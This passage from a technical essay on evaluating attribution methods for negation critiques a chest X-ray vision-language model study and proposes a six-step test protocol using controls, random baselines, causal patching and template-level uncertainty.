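A method can also fail because the test is too insensitive to detect a good explanation. Xie and Al-Moubayed made their minimal pairs to check for this, using edits that should have a known effect. They deleted a sentiment word only if the sentence had no other, since a second would still convey sentiment after the edit. If a test cannot detect even an obvious effect like this, its result for "not" is weak evidence about the method.

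### A score for "no" in chest X-rays

In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) conclude that training CheXagent on pairs of opposite prompts and images helps it understand clinical negation, which is a strong claim to base on a small change in attribution. The version they studied matches chest X-rays with descriptions. Before fine-tuning, it often retrieved images of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) when the prompt said there was none. They fine-tuned it in two ways, and only the second used the opposite pairs. The relative attribution to the negation word was 0.107 in the original model, 0.112 after the first kind of training and 0.127 after the second.

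Retrieval accuracy on negated prompts rose by nearly 15%, so the model did improve at its task. But the attributions add little to this evidence, because they appear to come from a single prompt, without error bars or scores from repeated training runs. It is also unclear whether 0.127 is high, because if the scores add up to 1, the average in a prompt of eight tokens is 0.125. The retrieval test covered one medical condition, with 99 prompts and 70 images.

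With only one condition, the model could learn that "no" goes with a clear X-ray, whatever else is in the prompt. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in ConCLIP, a model trained with the method that Vu and Sheshappanavar adapted. ConCLIP represents all negated captions in nearly the same way, regardless of what is negated. On a standard retrieval test, it still ranked the labelled image first in 26% of cases, compared with 24% for the original CLIP. Sammani and colleagues had another model check separately whether each image showed the requested content and whether it lacked the negated object. On simple queries, ConCLIP's first image passed both checks 30.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for CLIP.

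Vu and Sheshappanavar found that their second model grouped negated prompts into compact clusters, and they consider this further evidence of understanding. If the model had the same fault as ConCLIP, the clusters would look much the same, because all the negated prompts deny the same condition. Nobody has checked whether it does. These prompts would help:

| Prompt | Effusion present? | What it tests |
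|---|---|---|
| "No change in the pleural effusion" | Yes | Whether "no" always leads to a clear X-ray |
| "No pneumothorax" (air around the lung) | Not stated | Whether the model registers which condition the prompt denies |
| "The pleural spaces are clear" | No | The same meaning without "no" |
| "Pleural effusion is not absent" | Yes | Double negation |
| "Small pleural effusion" | Yes | The effect of any extra word |

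The claim would also need several training runs, to measure how much the score varies by chance, and one run on affirmative prompts alone, to check whether any further training raises it. Finally, the researchers could swap "no" for "small" and measure how the match with each kind of X-ray changes. If the swap does not change the match more in the fine-tuned model than in the original, the higher attribution is probably not a sign of better understanding.

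### A test protocol

These controls can be combined into a test with six steps.

1. **Select pairs by the measured change in logits.** Run the model on both sentences and record the change in the logit that the method will explain. Include pairs with a large change and pairs with almost none, because a faithful method should treat them differently. Selecting by the answer alone would miss the pairs that Zhou and colleagues found, in which the logits shift but the answer stays wrong. Measuring takes only two runs per pair, but the selection will differ between models, which makes them harder to compare.

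2. **Add matched controls.** For each pair, write a version with a neutral adverb, one with a label-preserving negation, one with a double negation and one with an opposite. These help separate the meaning of the negation from the presence of "not" or of any extra word. The model has to process about three times as many sentences, and people have to check that each control means what it should.

3. **Include a random-score baseline.** Compare the method with random scores on the same sentences. For long texts, 50 random selections make the test about 50 times as expensive. In a five-word sentence there are only five ways to highlight one word, so a researcher can try them all. A random method will pick the best of the five 20% of the time, so a single sentence proves very little. Sparse features need a baseline too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*,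 found that autoencoders with partly random, frozen components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor.

4. **Score "not" and the other words separately.** Report the score of "not", the agreement between the rankings of the shared words, and the interaction between "not" and the word it negates. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, which a combined score would hide. The interaction takes four runs per sentence. Having three results also makes it easier to pick a favourable one afterwards, so the researcher should choose the main measure in advance.

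5. **Compare with causal interventions.** Patch the model's activations on the same sentences and check whether the attributions match the measured effects, using randomly chosen components as a control. This tests the explanation without deleting any words. It takes many more runs and requires access to the model's activations, which outside researchers usually do not have for commercial models.

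6. **Report uncertainty by template.** Sentences from one template tend to give similar results, so they are not independent evidence. With *k* templates of *m* sentences each, and a correlation of ρ between results from the same template, the effective number of independent sentences is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If results within a template have a correlation of 0.3, 250 sentences from 10 templates of 25 give only about as much information as 30 independent sentences. To calculate the uncertainty, the researcher should therefore resample whole templates instead of single sentences. This takes almost no computation, but it gives wider error bars. Narrowing them much requires new templates, because even an unlimited number of sentences from the same ten would be equivalent to only about 33 independent ones.
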